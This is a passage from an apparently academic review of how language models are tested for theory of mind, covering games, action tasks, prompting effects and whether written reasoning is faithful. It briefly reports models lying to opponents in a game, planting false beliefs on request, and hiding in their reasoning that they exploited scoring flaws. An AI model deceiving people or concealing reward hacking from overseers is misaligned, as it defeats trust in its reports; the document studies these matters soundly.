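Mistral's model Mixtral showed the same gap in two other games. One was the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. The other was the battle of the sexes, in which two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. Yuling Gu and colleagues used a test called SimpleToM and found a related gap between stating what a character knows and predicting what the character will do.

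The high rates of correct prediction are weaker evidence of understanding than they seem. After fifty rounds in which the word "Rock" follows the partner's name, any program that continues text will predict "Rock" again. When the researchers asked Mixtral a question about the partner's next move instead of letting it continue the record of play, its accuracy dropped from 96.7 to 59.6 per cent. Much of its literal theory of mind may therefore have been copying. If so, Mixtral had little understanding of its partner that it could have failed to use when choosing its own moves.

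Poor play is not clear evidence that a model misunderstands its partner either. Riemer and colleagues told a newer model, Llama 3 70B, which move the partner was about to make. It still gave up 0.24 points per round, three times as much as the simple program that had to learn everything from the rounds. Because the prompt included the partner's move, the model had nothing left to work out about the partner. Its remaining trouble was in using the payoffs or handling a long record of earlier rounds, and a defender would call either of these an auxiliary demand.

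The small reasoning model from DeepSeek had the opposite profile. It played almost perfectly against a partner with one fixed move, but its predictions were wrong more than a third of the time. Its regret in rock-paper-scissors rose to 0.91 against a partner whose moves depended on its own previous ones. Riemer and colleagues take the reversal as further evidence that neither ability implies the other. They differ here from Muchovej and colleagues, because they hold that a player can adapt perfectly well without any explicit model of its partner. The simple program in the table therefore meets their standard, even though it has no account of beliefs and desires and would fail the test with Jason.

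Newer models play such games much better. In the study by Sohail and colleagues, for example, GPT-5 outperformed people. In their game of employee and employer, GPT-4.1 raised its average payoff from 18.5 to 27.8, about the human level, when it had to predict the employer's move first and the choice then followed from the prediction. Sohail and colleagues did not ask GPT-5 for predictions because it already reasons before it answers. Their results therefore show that GPT-5 responds well to opponents, but not that its choices agree with what it would predict.

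### Tests in which the model has to act

Several tests from 2026 require actions that work only if the model takes account of what others know. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) uses a game in which the model and a teammate, B, play against C and D. The players watch objects go into and out of containers in a room, and some players leave and come back. At the end, one player has to name the contents of a container, and a right answer earns that player's team a point. Before that, the model can give up half a point to tell or ask a player something, or pass without losing points. Telling B helps if B missed a swap, because the team loses half a point but gains a whole one, whereas it wastes the half point if B already has the right answer.

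Ackerman tested 28 models and ten people. Without written reasoning, models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance. Some later ones matched people on questions about what B knew, but none did notably better than chance when it had missed something itself. In one scenario, the model puts a stapler in a bag and leaves while C is still in the room. C may have changed the contents, so the model should ask its teammate. This may be difficult partly because a narrator normally reports everything that matters, while the rules here state that the text omits whatever happens in the room while the player is out. The model therefore has to recognize that something may have happened that the text doesn't mention. With written reasoning, the best models did almost perfectly at everything.

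Ackerman ran two controls on models that answered without reasoning. When a list of who knew what replaced the story, average accuracy on the models' own knowledge rose from 53 to 92 per cent, so they had understood the rules and payoffs. When the models had to say what a teammate with a false belief thought was in the container, they were right 99.7 per cent of the time. Yet they chose correctly only 64 per cent of the time in scenarios where they had to tell a teammate with a false belief and leave alone one with a true belief. They scored 89 per cent in another set of scenarios, which also required them to decide whether to tell B.

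In the easier set of scenarios, a teammate who needs no help has been in the room for the final change. In the harder set, the teammate has left, but the contents are the same as when he last saw them. A model that follows the absence rule and informs anyone who has left the room would get all of the easier scenarios right and half of the harder ones. With some errors and exceptions, it would score roughly the 89 and 64 per cent observed. The rule also gives the right answer about false beliefs, so the near-perfect answers there don't count against this explanation. However, Ackerman found that additional changes in what the players knew made the better models less accurate, while additional irrelevant events did not, which suggests that these models were tracking more than the length of the story.

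In the word-choosing game by Rocca and colleagues, the best choice for a tailor and a surgeon might be "stitches" if each knows the other's profession, "scalpel" if only the tailor does, and "bicycle" if neither does. The researchers had Gemini 3.1 Pro classify the mistakes in the models' written reasoning. When only one player knew the other's profession, the most common mistakes were about what the partner knew. In many failed games, however, the reasoning described both players' knowledge correctly and the pair still chose different words. This looks like a gap between knowing and doing, which *Agentic Large Language Models* treats as a deeper criticism of the tests than leaked questions, although a player can also reason correctly, choose the right word and lose because the partner chose the wrong one.

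The widest reported gap between answering questions and acting is in *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026). Its models control characters in a simulated house who have private information, access to different rooms and a limited number of messages. On the hard tasks, none of seven models completed any task in all three attempts, although on average they correctly answered 45 per cent of questions about what their partners knew. The task measure was stricter, because it required three successes in a row, while the questions were scored on single answers. On single attempts, the model listed as Gemini-Pro completed 7 per cent of the hard tasks and answered 63 per cent of the questions correctly. On the standard tasks, the completion rate was 39 per cent, higher than the 28 per cent of questions answered correctly. The program that wrote the hard tasks worked mostly from examples that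 models had already failed to complete, which helps to explain why the models did so much worse at acting than at answering questions on those tasks.

In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) reversed the false-belief story by giving the model a goal, such as making one character believe that an object is where it isn't, and letting it move people and objects between rooms. To give Nadia a false belief, it could put the sunglasses in the drawer while she watches, send her out, and then move them to the rucksack. GPT-5 achieved about 80 per cent of the 600 goals and was the only one of six models to do better than the 40 human participants. The comparison is rough because the participants used a click-and-drag display and had first passed two simple tasks.

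Slater and colleagues also wrote a question-and-answer version of every task, so the two forms can be compared task by task. On the 440 tasks that involved a false belief, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 355 as questions but only 209 as actions. GPT-5 did about equally well in both forms, passing 338 as questions and 350 as actions, but its failures hardly overlapped. It succeeded by acting on 82 per cent of the tasks whose questions it had answered correctly, and on 73 per cent of those whose questions it had got wrong. The difference between the forms may partly explain this. The questions were about a story that the researchers' program had generated, while in the action version GPT-5 could choose its own, perhaps simpler, route to the goal. So although one might expect the same tasks to be hard in both forms if GPT-5 used a single model of other minds, a mistake in one form need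 not recur in the other.

### Whether a language model could learn such a theory

A philosophical argument makes all these scores secondary. Tiehen (2026), in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, argues that language models cannot have a theory of mind, because theory of mind is a theory about causes and models cannot understand causes. It would follow that they cannot really assert or request anything, because on the view of speech Tiehen adopts, a speaker must intend to affect what a listener thinks.

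The first premise comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who developed a mathematics of cause and effect. Church records from Murcia, Spain, for 1600 to 1836 show that rain was 71 per cent more likely on days within a month after the church had held prayers for it, so P(rain | prayer) is greater than P(rain). It doesn't follow that P(rain | do(prayer)) is greater than P(rain), where "do" means that somebody intervenes and prays, whatever the weather has been. The economists who studied the records think that droughts lead to prayers and also tend to end in rain. The correlation is also what we would see if prayer brought rain, so a learner with only the correlation and no causal assumptions cannot tell which explanation is right. Pearl holds that standard language models are in this situation, because they learn only which words are likely to follow which.

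Tiehen explains the models' success on tests in the same way. A child has to infer Joanna's pain from her crying, because pain is hidden. In the sentence "Joanna is crying because she is in pain", the word "pain" is as visible as the word "crying", so a model can learn from such text how the words are used together. It can then answer questions about pain without inferring a hidden cause.

The premise about learning is the weak one. Pearl's result applies to a learner that only observes events, such as the dates of prayers and rain. Written text also contains reports of interventions, from clinical trials to somebody unplugging a lamp to see whether the humming stops, and many direct statements about what causes what. Tiehen could reply that a model learns only how the word "causes" is used, but that objection is about whether text can convey meaning, and Pearl's mathematics doesn't support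 it. Developers also train many models by rewarding successful attempts at tasks, which gives the models experience of acting as well as observing. Tiehen acknowledges that other researchers dispute Pearl's claim, and mainly wants to work out what follows if it is true.

The premise that theory of mind is a causal theory can also be disputed. Tiehen sets aside the rival view, that people understand others by simulating them, without arguing against it. Readers who hold that view can accept only that the argument's conclusion follows if theory of mind is a causal theory.

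Tiehen also proposes checking the conclusion against behaviour, arguing that theory of mind is so useful that a model with it should constantly lie, threaten, plead or trade information to achieve its goals. Tiehen finds the evidence of this "very underwhelming" and says that regular, purposeful lying would be far more convincing than any score on a false-belief task. The most advanced reasoning models did lie in Ackerman's game, whose rules mention that players need not tell the truth. They gave up half a point to lie to an opponent who would otherwise have answered correctly, but not when the opponent was already wrong. GPT-5 also planted false beliefs in research by Slater and colleagues. But the researchers supplied the goal in both cases, and Tiehen wants to see models manipulate people in pursuit of their own goals.

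If a model did not manipulate people, that would prove little, because Tiehen's test cannot distinguish a model that has learned not to manipulate from one that is unable to. Ackerman found that the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lied less than earlier versions, possibly because of how the companies train the models' character.

### How much consistency people show

People don't always act on what they know about others either. Someone may know how a brother will take a remark about his driving and still make it. Children who pass the false-belief task often fail its easier control, although they do well when they can act on an adult's pointing. Adults failed half of the altered stories that Strachan and colleagues gave them. We don't conclude that these people lack theory of mind, so defenders can fairly ask why a model's mismatches should count more heavily against it.

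One answer is that the remark to the brother isn't a relevant mismatch, because the speaker expected the reaction and either wanted it or lost patience. A closer parallel would be a person who wants to win and expects rock every time, but still plays scissors in a third of a hundred rounds. That would puzzle anyone. The ten people in Ackerman's study did about equally well on all parts of the game, including the part about their own knowledge. But Ackerman recruited them through online channels for AI safety research and suspects they were more attentive than most.

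Slater and colleagues also report that people's success varied less than GPT-5's between settings such as a hotel and a wedding. The typical spread was about 1 percentage point for people and 5 for GPT-5. With 120 tasks per setting, chance alone could produce a spread of nearly 4 points, so the gap is weak evidence of a real difference. Muchovej and colleagues tested no people, so it is hard to say how much inconsistency on Jason's scenes should count against a model.

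A program can also give consistent answers without representing what anyone believes. One that uses the absence rule could predict that Nadia will look in the drawer if she was out of the room, infer that she was out if she looks there, and tell her about the move only if she was out. A test of consistency therefore needs the same variety of stories as a test of prediction, including some in which Nadia is away but learns of the move.

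### Where the three positions part

The three camps mostly accept the same results, but draw different conclusions from them.

| What a model does | "Passing shows a real ability" | "Models follow patterns in stories" | "Answers must fit together" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes new false-belief stories and their controls | It can probably attribute beliefs | It may know the plot | It has shown one use of a theory, and needs to show the others |
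| Fails when the container is transparent | It may have missed a physical fact | It followed the usual plot | Its theory, if it has one, is not general |
| Predicts rock but doesn't play paper | It understood the partner and failed at something else | It copied the prediction from earlier rounds | No single model guides both |
| Gives consistent answers that differ from people's | Tests made for people may underrate it | It still has to succeed in unfamiliar situations | It may have a theory of mind of its own |

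Defenders and story-pattern critics disagree about whether a general process or a collection of familiar plots produces the right answers. Results from a sufficiently new set of stories could change either side's mind. Those who ask for a causal model disagree with both about the standard a model should meet. A general process that answered every question about every new story would satisfy the defenders and answer most of the critics' objections. Muchovej and colleagues would still ask whether the same process also infers beliefs from actions, and Riemer and colleagues would ask whether the model responds well to a partner. Tiehen would doubt that training on text could produce a theory of mind at all.

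They also disagree about how to interpret a model that succeeds in one format and fails in another. Defenders accept the success as evidence and look for some other demand of the task that explains the failure, while their opponents give weight to the failure and suspect that a shortcut produced the success. The models Ackerman tested reported a teammate's false belief almost perfectly but then often chose the wrong move, a result that fits both readings. Deciding between them would require knowing whether whatever produces the report also helps choose the move.

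## How questions and answers already in the prompt change the result

A model that correctly reports a teammate's false belief may still fail to use it when choosing a move. A tester can check this by leaving the report in the prompt and asking for the move again. Questions that appear with their answers before the test question are called in-context pairs. They may be solved examples written by the tester or questions the model answered earlier in the chat. Either kind can raise a failing score to a nearly perfect one.

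A score reflects both the model and the prompt. Two teams can give the same model the same story and reach opposite conclusions because they put different text around the story.

### Two solved problems

Rahimi Moghaddam and Honey (2023), in *Boosting Theory-of-Mind Performance in Large Language Models via Prompting*, measured the effect on four OpenAI models. They adapted 16 short stories that neuroscientists had used to locate the brain areas involved in theory of mind. In one, Sarah puts her high heels under her dress and goes shopping. Her sister borrows the shoes and later puts them under Sarah's bed. When Sarah gets ready for the dance, the model has to say whether she assumes her shoes are under her dress. Each model answered every question 20 times in its own words, starting afresh each time, which gave 320 answers per model for each type of prompt.

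The simplest prompt contained only the story and the question. A second added "Let's think step by step". A third began with two solved problems. In one, Anne makes lasagna in a blue dish and leaves, and Ian eats it and refills the dish with spaghetti. According to the solution, Anne wasn't there, so she doesn't know about the spaghetti and doesn't think the dish contains it. In the other, some girls are asleep when a power cut melts their ice cream. The fourth prompt combined the solved problems with the step-by-step instruction.

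| Model | Story and question only | Solved problems and step-by-step instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | about 79% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | about 50% | 91% |
| Davinci-3 | about 63% | 83% |

The step-by-step instruction alone gave GPT-4 about 10 of its 21 extra points. The fourth model, Davinci-2, gained nothing from any of the prompts. It was also the only one that OpenAI had not trained on people's ratings of its answers, so Rahimi Moghaddam and Honey suggest that this training helps a model use examples. Their explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from a single model.

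The 125 people who took the same test online scored 87 per cent. GPT-4 scored lower than they did with the plainest prompt and higher with the fullest, so a tester who tried only one of these prompts could have reported either result. But the people had 18 seconds to read each story and then saw the question on a new screen, while the story stayed in GPT-4's prompt with the question. Rahimi Moghaddam and Honey acknowledge in their supplement that these differences rule out a direct comparison, although their abstract puts the two scores side by side.

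GPT-4 can't have got its perfect score by copying answers from the solved examples. Both end in "No", which is the right answer to only eight of the 16 test questions. Copying the reasoning is harder to rule out. Both examples rely on the inference that people who were away or asleep during an event don't know about it, which is close to the absence rule that a cruder program could use for Nadia's sunglasses.

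Rahimi Moghaddam and Honey reply that some of the test stories need a different inference, because the person arrives later and sees the result. In one, Nathan moves Susie's car into the garage at night to make room for his minivan, and the question is whether Susie sees the minivan in the driveway when she wakes up. Five of the 16 questions are like this one, about what somebody will see or find. GPT-4 got them right, so it wasn't applying the absence rule to every story. But a reader can answer these five without considering anyone's beliefs. The best way to expose a model that had learned the absence rule from the examples would be a story in which someone who was away hears about the event from somebody else, and none of the 16 stories includes this.

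The scoring also matters, especially for GPT-3.5-Turbo, which had the largest gain. With the plainest prompt, it lost most of its points by replying that the story didn't contain enough information. Rahimi Moghaddam and Honey marked such replies wrong, but they gave credit if the model mentioned the right reasoning as one of several possibilities, for instance by saying that the answer depended on whether the sister had told Sarah. A longer answer is more likely to include the right possibility, so part of the 41-point gain may come from fuller, less cautious answers.

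### Examples about maps and lunches

If the models had merely copied reasoning about minds from the examples, examples about other things should not have helped. Rahimi Moghaddam and Honey tested this on the stories that the models had failed with the plainest prompt. GPT-4 had failed four, which it got right 16 per cent of the time, and Davinci-3 had failed six, which it never got right. In one of GPT-4's stories, Jill orders her usual latte, the cashier misunderstands and makes a mocha, and the question is whether Jill thinks her drink will taste like a mocha.

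The prompts then included one of three pairs of solved problems before these stories. The first pair was the lasagna and ice cream problems. The second was about pictures and maps, such as an explorer's map of an island that rising water has since mostly covered. The third required ordinary inference, such as whether Lucy's roommate will have her own lunch to eat after Lucy takes it to work by mistake. All three pairs raised both models' scores.

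In a preliminary test, the examples about minds, together with the step-by-step instruction, also improved the answers of Davinci-3 and GPT-3.5-Turbo to eight ordinary inference questions, such as whether a cake will be overcooked. Rahimi Moghaddam and Honey conclude that the examples get a model to set out its reasoning before it answers, whatever the subject, which would mean that the examples taught the models little or nothing about beliefs.

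The evidence is weak, however, because there were only four stories, so a complete change in the answers to one moves GPT-4's average by 25 points. Choosing stories that the models had failed also made a rise likely. Davinci-3 started at zero, so its score could not fall, and on yes-or-no questions even a prompt that made it answer at random would have raised its score to about 50 per cent. Putting irrelevant text of the same length before the question would have shown how much of the rise came from adding text, whatever it said.

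The map examples are also closer to beliefs than they seem. An old map shows the island as it used to be, just as Nadia still believes her sunglasses are where they used to be. Sahin and colleagues found that some of the same attention heads in a model respond to both kinds of mismatch. The roommate's lunch is a better control in this respect because nothing in that problem is an outdated record.

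All three pairs contained written reasoning, which may be why they helped. In a 2022 study by Maarten Sap and colleagues, models performed poorly even when given examples that contained only questions and answers. Sarıtaş, Tezören and Durmazkeser (2025), in *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models*, report that accuracy in that study stopped improving as the number of examples grew, probably because the models defaulted to the object's most recent location. Their review found that examples generally help on theory-of-mind tests, most reliably when they include reasoning. Telling a model to think step by step without giving it an example has had mixed results. In one comparison of ten models, it lowered the average score by 2.1 per cent.

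According to the review, a model may also favour whichever answer occurs most often in the examples or comes last, and changing the order of the examples can change the result. A tester who uses two examples should therefore balance their answers and repeat the test with the order reversed.

### When the model's own answer stays in the prompt

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, used pairs that the model had supplied itself. Their stories have only two sentences. In one, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks up the can in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The story doesn't mention that she can't see into the can. Each story comes with three questions:

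- **Awareness:** Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould?
- **Behaviour:** Will she pay for the chips or report the mould?
- **Judgment:** She paid for them. Was that reasonable?

Language models drafted 3,600 such stories in ten kinds of everyday setting, and the researchers kept the 1,147 that three human checkers accepted on every point. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50 per cent. When asked each question separately, the tested models did well on the first and much worse on the other two.

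| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 97.8% | 58.2% | 10.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |

GPT-4o's score of 15 per cent is far worse than guessing on a question with two options. It consistently judged people like Mary as if they knew what the reader knows, although it almost always answered correctly when asked whether they knew. The last two models in the table reason before they answer, and their scores also drop, though DeepSeek-R1's drops less.

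Gu and colleagues then repeated the behaviour and judgment questions with a reminder. The prompt contained the story about Mary, the awareness question, the model's answer to it (normally "No"), and then the question of what she would do next.

| Model | Behaviour, without and with reminder | Judgment, without and with reminder |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.5% → 82.8% | 15.3% → 42.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 58.2% → 89.5% | 10.0% → 25.8% |
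| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67.0% → 96.9% | 24.9% → 84.1% |

A story about William shows how the reminder can change a single answer. William has a large, infected spider bite on his lower stomach, and a coworker invites him to the company's beach volleyball tournament. The coworker expects him to accept enthusiastically and doesn't suggest that he see a doctor. The question is whether the coworker's behavior is reasonable.

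The researchers told Claude 3.5 Sonnet in both versions of the prompt to reason step by step and consider what each person was aware of. Without the reminder, Claude noted that the story doesn't say whether the coworker knows about the bite, then called the coworker's behaviour unreasonable "regardless of awareness of the specific issue", because people may have many reasons to decline an invitation. With the reminder, it started from its earlier answer that the coworker was probably unaware of the bite, reasoned that the coworker had no cause to bring up a doctor, and judged the behaviour reasonable. The first answer isn't absurd, since it is a little presumptuous to expect enthusiasm from anyone, but the reminder kept Claude from replacing the question about the bite with one about good manners.

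The reminder contained only facts the model had already produced. This is good evidence that a model can fail a question even when it can supply the information needed to answer it. But the reminder also signals that Mary's awareness matters for what comes next. People who answered a sample of the questions scored much more evenly across all three kinds, so they mostly seem to have noticed without a reminder that her awareness mattered.

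Gu and colleagues tried other prompts that help separate the effect of a hint from the effect of being given an answer. A general instruction to consider everyone's mental state did not help GPT-4o, whose behaviour score went from 49.5 to 47.3 per cent. Telling it to reason step by step and think carefully about what each person is or isn't aware of raised that score to 87.4 per cent and its judgment score to 86.7. Both are higher than its scores with the reminder alone, although this prompt gave it no answer. GPT-4o apparently needed to be told to consider awareness and given room to work out the consequences. With both the step-by-step instruction and the reminder, it scored about 94 per cent on each question.

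The judgment scores may also be low because of the question's wording, which has little to do with reasoning about minds. The question states that Mary paid for the chips and did not report the mould, and readers could take that contrast to mean that she knew about the mould and had a choice. Gu and colleagues tried other wordings on three models, and because no score exceeded 30 per cent, they blame the models rather than the wording. But the alternative questions they list all keep the contrast, and most strengthen it by stating that Mary "chose" one action and not the other. The contrast evidently misled people less than the models. Even so, a question that didn't mention reporting the mould would be a fairer test of whether the models can judge what she did.

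The researchers tested the reminder only on models from 2024 and earlier, but such prompts can also help newer models. In the 2026 studies of games, GPT-4.1 did better when it had to predict its opponent's move first, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better when the prompt told it to think about what its partner knew.

### Cutting the story down to what the character knows

*Think Twice* (Wilf, Lee and colleagues, 2023) splits the test into two prompts. The first gives the model the story and asks which events the character knows about. The second gives it only those events and asks the test question. The method is based on the theory that people understand someone else by putting themselves in that person's place.

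Asking the model in one prompt to list what the character knew, and in a second to answer from that list, raised GPT-4's score on false-belief questions from the ToMi set from 25.5 to 87.8 per cent and GPT-3.5's from 67.3 to 81. Splitting the task in two was not enough by itself. GPT-3.5 scored only 31.8 per cent when the first prompt asked for general step-by-step reasoning instead of the list. It scored 58.8 per cent when a single prompt contained both steps, and it often answered from the actual state of the world, which that prompt still described.

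Wilf and colleagues conclude that models are better at reasoning about minds than a single prompt reveals. But their second prompt no longer requires the model to keep Nadia's belief apart from reality, which is the point of a false-belief task. If the model correctly removes what Nadia doesn't know, the remaining story is that she puts her sunglasses in the drawer and goes out to the garden. A program that always names the first place the sunglasses are put will answer "drawer", and so will one that always names the last, because the story now mentions only one.

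The procedure therefore requires theory of mind mostly in the first step, working out what Nadia knows. Success there counts in the model's favour, although the tester had to tell it to take that step. When human annotators did the filtering, GPT-3.5 scored 96 per cent, which shows that it could find an object's location in a story that mentioned only one relevant place. When GPT-3.5 did the filtering itself, three solved examples of that step raised its score from 81 to 85.5 per cent, so examples helped a little with the part that requires thinking about what someone knows.

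Text that describes a personality can also change scores, even when it has no bearing on the question. In *PHAnToM*, Tan, Yeo and colleagues (2024) told several small models and GPT-3.5 to imagine being a person with a certain trait, then asked them what the characters in a conversation knew and believed. A manipulative, "Machiavellian" persona lowered Llama 2's score by 33 points on judging whether a character could answer a question. GPT-3.5 changed much less, with gains of at most about 5 points. Tan and colleagues relate the differences to how social each trait is. But the same Machiavellian persona raised another small model's score by 6.3 points on a related task, so part of the effect may be that small models are sensitive to any change in the prompt. On SimpleToM, the gap between awareness and the other two questions remained under five personas, including a lawyer and a clinical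 psychologist.

### Revealing an ability, teaching a rule or clarifying the question

Suppose a model answers "rucksack" when asked where Nadia will look, but "drawer" if two solved problems come first. It may already have been able to work out what Nadia believes, but needed the examples to prompt it to do so. It may have picked up a rule from the examples, such as that people who were away don't know what happened. Or it may have misread the question, perhaps as asking where Nadia *should* look, until the examples showed what the tester meant.

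Defenders of the models can argue that the first score was too low, either because the models had hidden abilities or because they misread the questions. Critics suspect that the examples taught the models how to pass. Hu and colleagues count in-context learning as a way of "training away" a test, because a model can come to pass by adjusting to the items in its prompt without changing its method. Two solved problems can give a model a rule that fits most of 16 new stories, even though they don't contain the answers.

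Testers can separate these explanations by changing the examples, the story or the question.

| Change to the test | If the model now answers correctly | If it now answers wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| The solved problems have wrong or shuffled answers | It did not need the answers, and perhaps the questions were enough | It relied on the answers |
| The solved problems have nothing to do with minds | It did not need a lesson about beliefs | It may have needed one |
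| The examples stay the same, but Tom calls out to Nadia that he moved the sunglasses | It learned more than "absent people don't know" | It probably learned that rule |
| There are no examples, but the question is clearer | It had probably misread the question | Misreading was not the main problem |

Testers also need to ask about awareness and behaviour in separate sessions. In the same chat, the first answer can affect the second, and the scores then no longer measure what the model does unprompted. Gu and colleagues found the gap between awareness and behaviour because they first asked the questions separately, and they could then measure the effect of combining them.

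The studies of these prompts cover only part of the table. Rahimi Moghaddam and Honey used only nine stories to test the effect of examples that weren't about minds, and all their examples had correct answers. In SimpleToM, some reminders were wrong because they repeated the model's own wrong answers. GPT-3.5 got only 36.5 per cent of the awareness questions right, so most of its reminders were misleading, and its behaviour score rose only from 7.6 to 12.2 per cent. We would expect a small rise if reminders help only when they are correct. But GPT-3.5 also often failed to use the correct ones, since it would have scored at least 36.5 per cent if it had acted on all of them.

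An employee-employer game gives a clearer example of wrong answers doing no harm. Gemini 2.0 Flash earned more when it had to predict the employer's moves first, even though its predictions were worse than chance. If Sohail and colleagues had not checked the predictions, the higher earnings would have looked like evidence of a hidden ability to predict the employer's moves.

GPT-4's errors on faux pas stories disappeared when Strachan and colleagues reworded the question, without giving the model any solved examples. This is good evidence that the original wording caused the errors on this test.

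Teaching is the least likely explanation for the gains in SimpleToM, because the models produced the awareness answers themselves and GPT-4o did even better with an instruction that contained no answer. Its difficulty was recognising that awareness mattered. Defenders can say the model had the ability but needed a cue. Those who expect a model's answers to fit together can reply that using what Mary knows to predict what she does is itself a central part of theory of mind. The second view is stronger in practice, because people who ask a chatbot for advice about a colleague won't usually begin by asking what the colleague knows. The score without the reminder is therefore the better guide to how the chatbot will do.

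For the stories about Sarah and Jill, it is unclear whether the examples in the prompt brought out an ability the model already had or taught it how to answer. The examples about maps and lunches favour an existing ability, but nine hand-picked stories are too few to rule out teaching. A larger test with shuffled answers, and with characters who were away but heard the news, would be easy to run.

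### People also get instructions and practice

Another argument for putting examples in the prompt is that people seldom take a psychological test without preparation. Andrew Lampinen has argued that comparing people with models is unfair if only the people get instructions and practice, and Hu and colleagues cite his work when they call for "species-fair" evaluations. In the study by Slater and colleagues, for instance, the human participants had to pass two simple tasks before the real ones. On this view, a model that fails without examples may be like a person who starts a test before anyone has explained the task.

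The people Rahimi Moghaddam and Honey tested also had some practice, because they answered questions about a series of stories in one sitting and could get used to the kind of question. But the researchers restarted the models before every answer.

Practice examples vary in how much of the solution they reveal. Showing someone which button means "yes" explains the task without helping with any of the stories. The solution to the lasagna problem reveals much more, because it states that Anne doesn't know about the spaghetti and explains why, which is the inference the test is supposed to measure. The procedure Rahimi Moghaddam and Honey describe for their human participants includes no comparable solution.

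A fairer comparison would give people and models the same examples and report both groups' scores with and without them. If two solved problems also raised people's scores from 87 per cent to nearly 100, people had most likely been misreading questions or overlooking details, since adults don't need to learn that someone who has left the house can't see what is in the fridge. That would make it easier to explain GPT-4's improvement on the same stories in the same way. If people stayed at 87 per cent, GPT-4 would have gained something from the examples that people either didn't need or couldn't use.

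## Whether a model's written reasoning shows how it reached the answer

Solved examples seem to help a model partly because they get it to write out steps before it answers. Reasoning models do this without examples. Given the story about Nadia, such a model might write that she put the sunglasses in the drawer, that she was in the garden when Tom moved them, that nobody told her, and that she will therefore look in the drawer. If this text describes how the model got its answer, a tester can read it to find out whether the model considered what Nadia saw and heard or only applied the absence rule.

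A model produces its written reasoning in the same way as its answer, as a response to the story. The reasoning then stays in the prompt, so the answer can depend on it. But the model's activations may already have favoured an answer, such as "drawer", before it wrote anything, and it may then have written the kind of explanation that usually goes with that answer.

A model's written reasoning can leave out things that influenced its answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that models that exploited flaws in how they were scored seldom mentioned doing so in their reasoning. Written reasoning can also contain mistakes that the answers don't share. *OmniToM* (2026) had models write out characters' beliefs and, separately, answer questions about the same stories. Some models answered every question about a story correctly but made errors when writing out the beliefs. Because the beliefs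 and the answers came from separate prompts, the written beliefs can't establish what caused the answers. An explanation that a model gives when a tester asks afterwards why it answered as it did can't establish this either.

### Reasoning models and altered stories

De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, tested GPT-5, Grok 3 mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Anthropic's Claude. They tested Claude with and without reasoning, because it was the only model whose reasoning they could switch off. All the models scored almost perfectly on the classic false-belief stories and the strange stories, and Claude did equally well either way. On stories with several levels of beliefs about beliefs, Claude scored 100 per cent with reasoning and 92 per cent without.

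Altered stories showed the clearest difference. De Haan and colleagues wrote new ones based on Ullman's principles. They gave full marks for a correct answer with correct reasoning, and half marks if the reasoning was close or the model corrected itself when asked to explain. The table gives separate results for two stories that nearly every model failed.

| Model | Other altered stories (10 questions) | The two hardest stories (4 questions) |
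|---|---|---|
| Claude with reasoning | 10 | 0 |
| Claude without reasoning | 7 | 0 |
| Grok 3 mini | 9 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 9 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 8.5 | 1 |

In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it, writes a label and reads "nike shoes". Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains Nike shoes. When the testers asked "Why?", it replied "You're right to question this!" and changed its answer to toys. De Haan and colleagues gave Claude half marks and concluded that it could solve the problem but didn't reliably find the solution.

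They interpret the whole gain as greater robustness rather than a new kind of social reasoning. They draw on research by Yang Yue and colleagues, who concluded in 2025 that reinforcement learning makes a model better at finding solutions it could already reach before training if given enough attempts. The success of earlier prompting methods also fits this view.

The interpretation is plausible, but three marks on ten questions are weak evidence for it. Claude may also have taken "Why?" as a sign that its first answer was wrong. And Claude has been through reasoning training even when its reasoning is switched off, so the comparison can't isolate what that training added. De Haan and colleagues propose comparing reasoning models with the models they were trained from, and counting a question as solved if at least one of several attempts is right. But if a question has two possible answers,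 random guessing would solve it within ten attempts 99.9 per cent of the time, so a tester would have to use questions with many possible answers or grade the reasoning too.

In one of the two hardest stories, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. Adu should see the flower when he comes back. In its reasoning, Claude listed every move correctly, then wrote "This is a classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu would look on the chest. The error is a strong example for critics who say models follow the usual plot. De Haan and colleagues think instead that the story requires a reader to picture the room. The wording may also have contributed, since the story states that Adu doesn't know what happened while he was away, a sentence that also complicated Ullman's versions.

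### More reasoning can favour the usual ending

De Haan and colleagues also cite benchmark scores from *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2025). Those scores support robustness less than the averages suggest. One test used reworded versions of the ToMi stories, and Kim and colleagues reported scores on its false-belief and true-belief questions separately.

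| Model | False belief | True belief |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% |
| GPT-4o, told to think step by step | 76.0% | 58.0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5% | 65.5% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 90.5% | 38.5% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% |

Raising the reasoning setting on OpenAI's o3-mini from low to high increased its score on false-belief questions from 62.5 to 99.5 per cent, but its average stayed at 64 per cent because it increasingly gave false-belief answers to true-belief questions too. Testing it only on false-belief stories would have suggested a huge improvement in theory of mind. With more reasoning, the larger model o1 improved from 37 to 49 per cent on true-belief questions and stayed above 95 per cent on false-belief ones, so longer reasoning doesn't always cause the shift seen in o3-mini.

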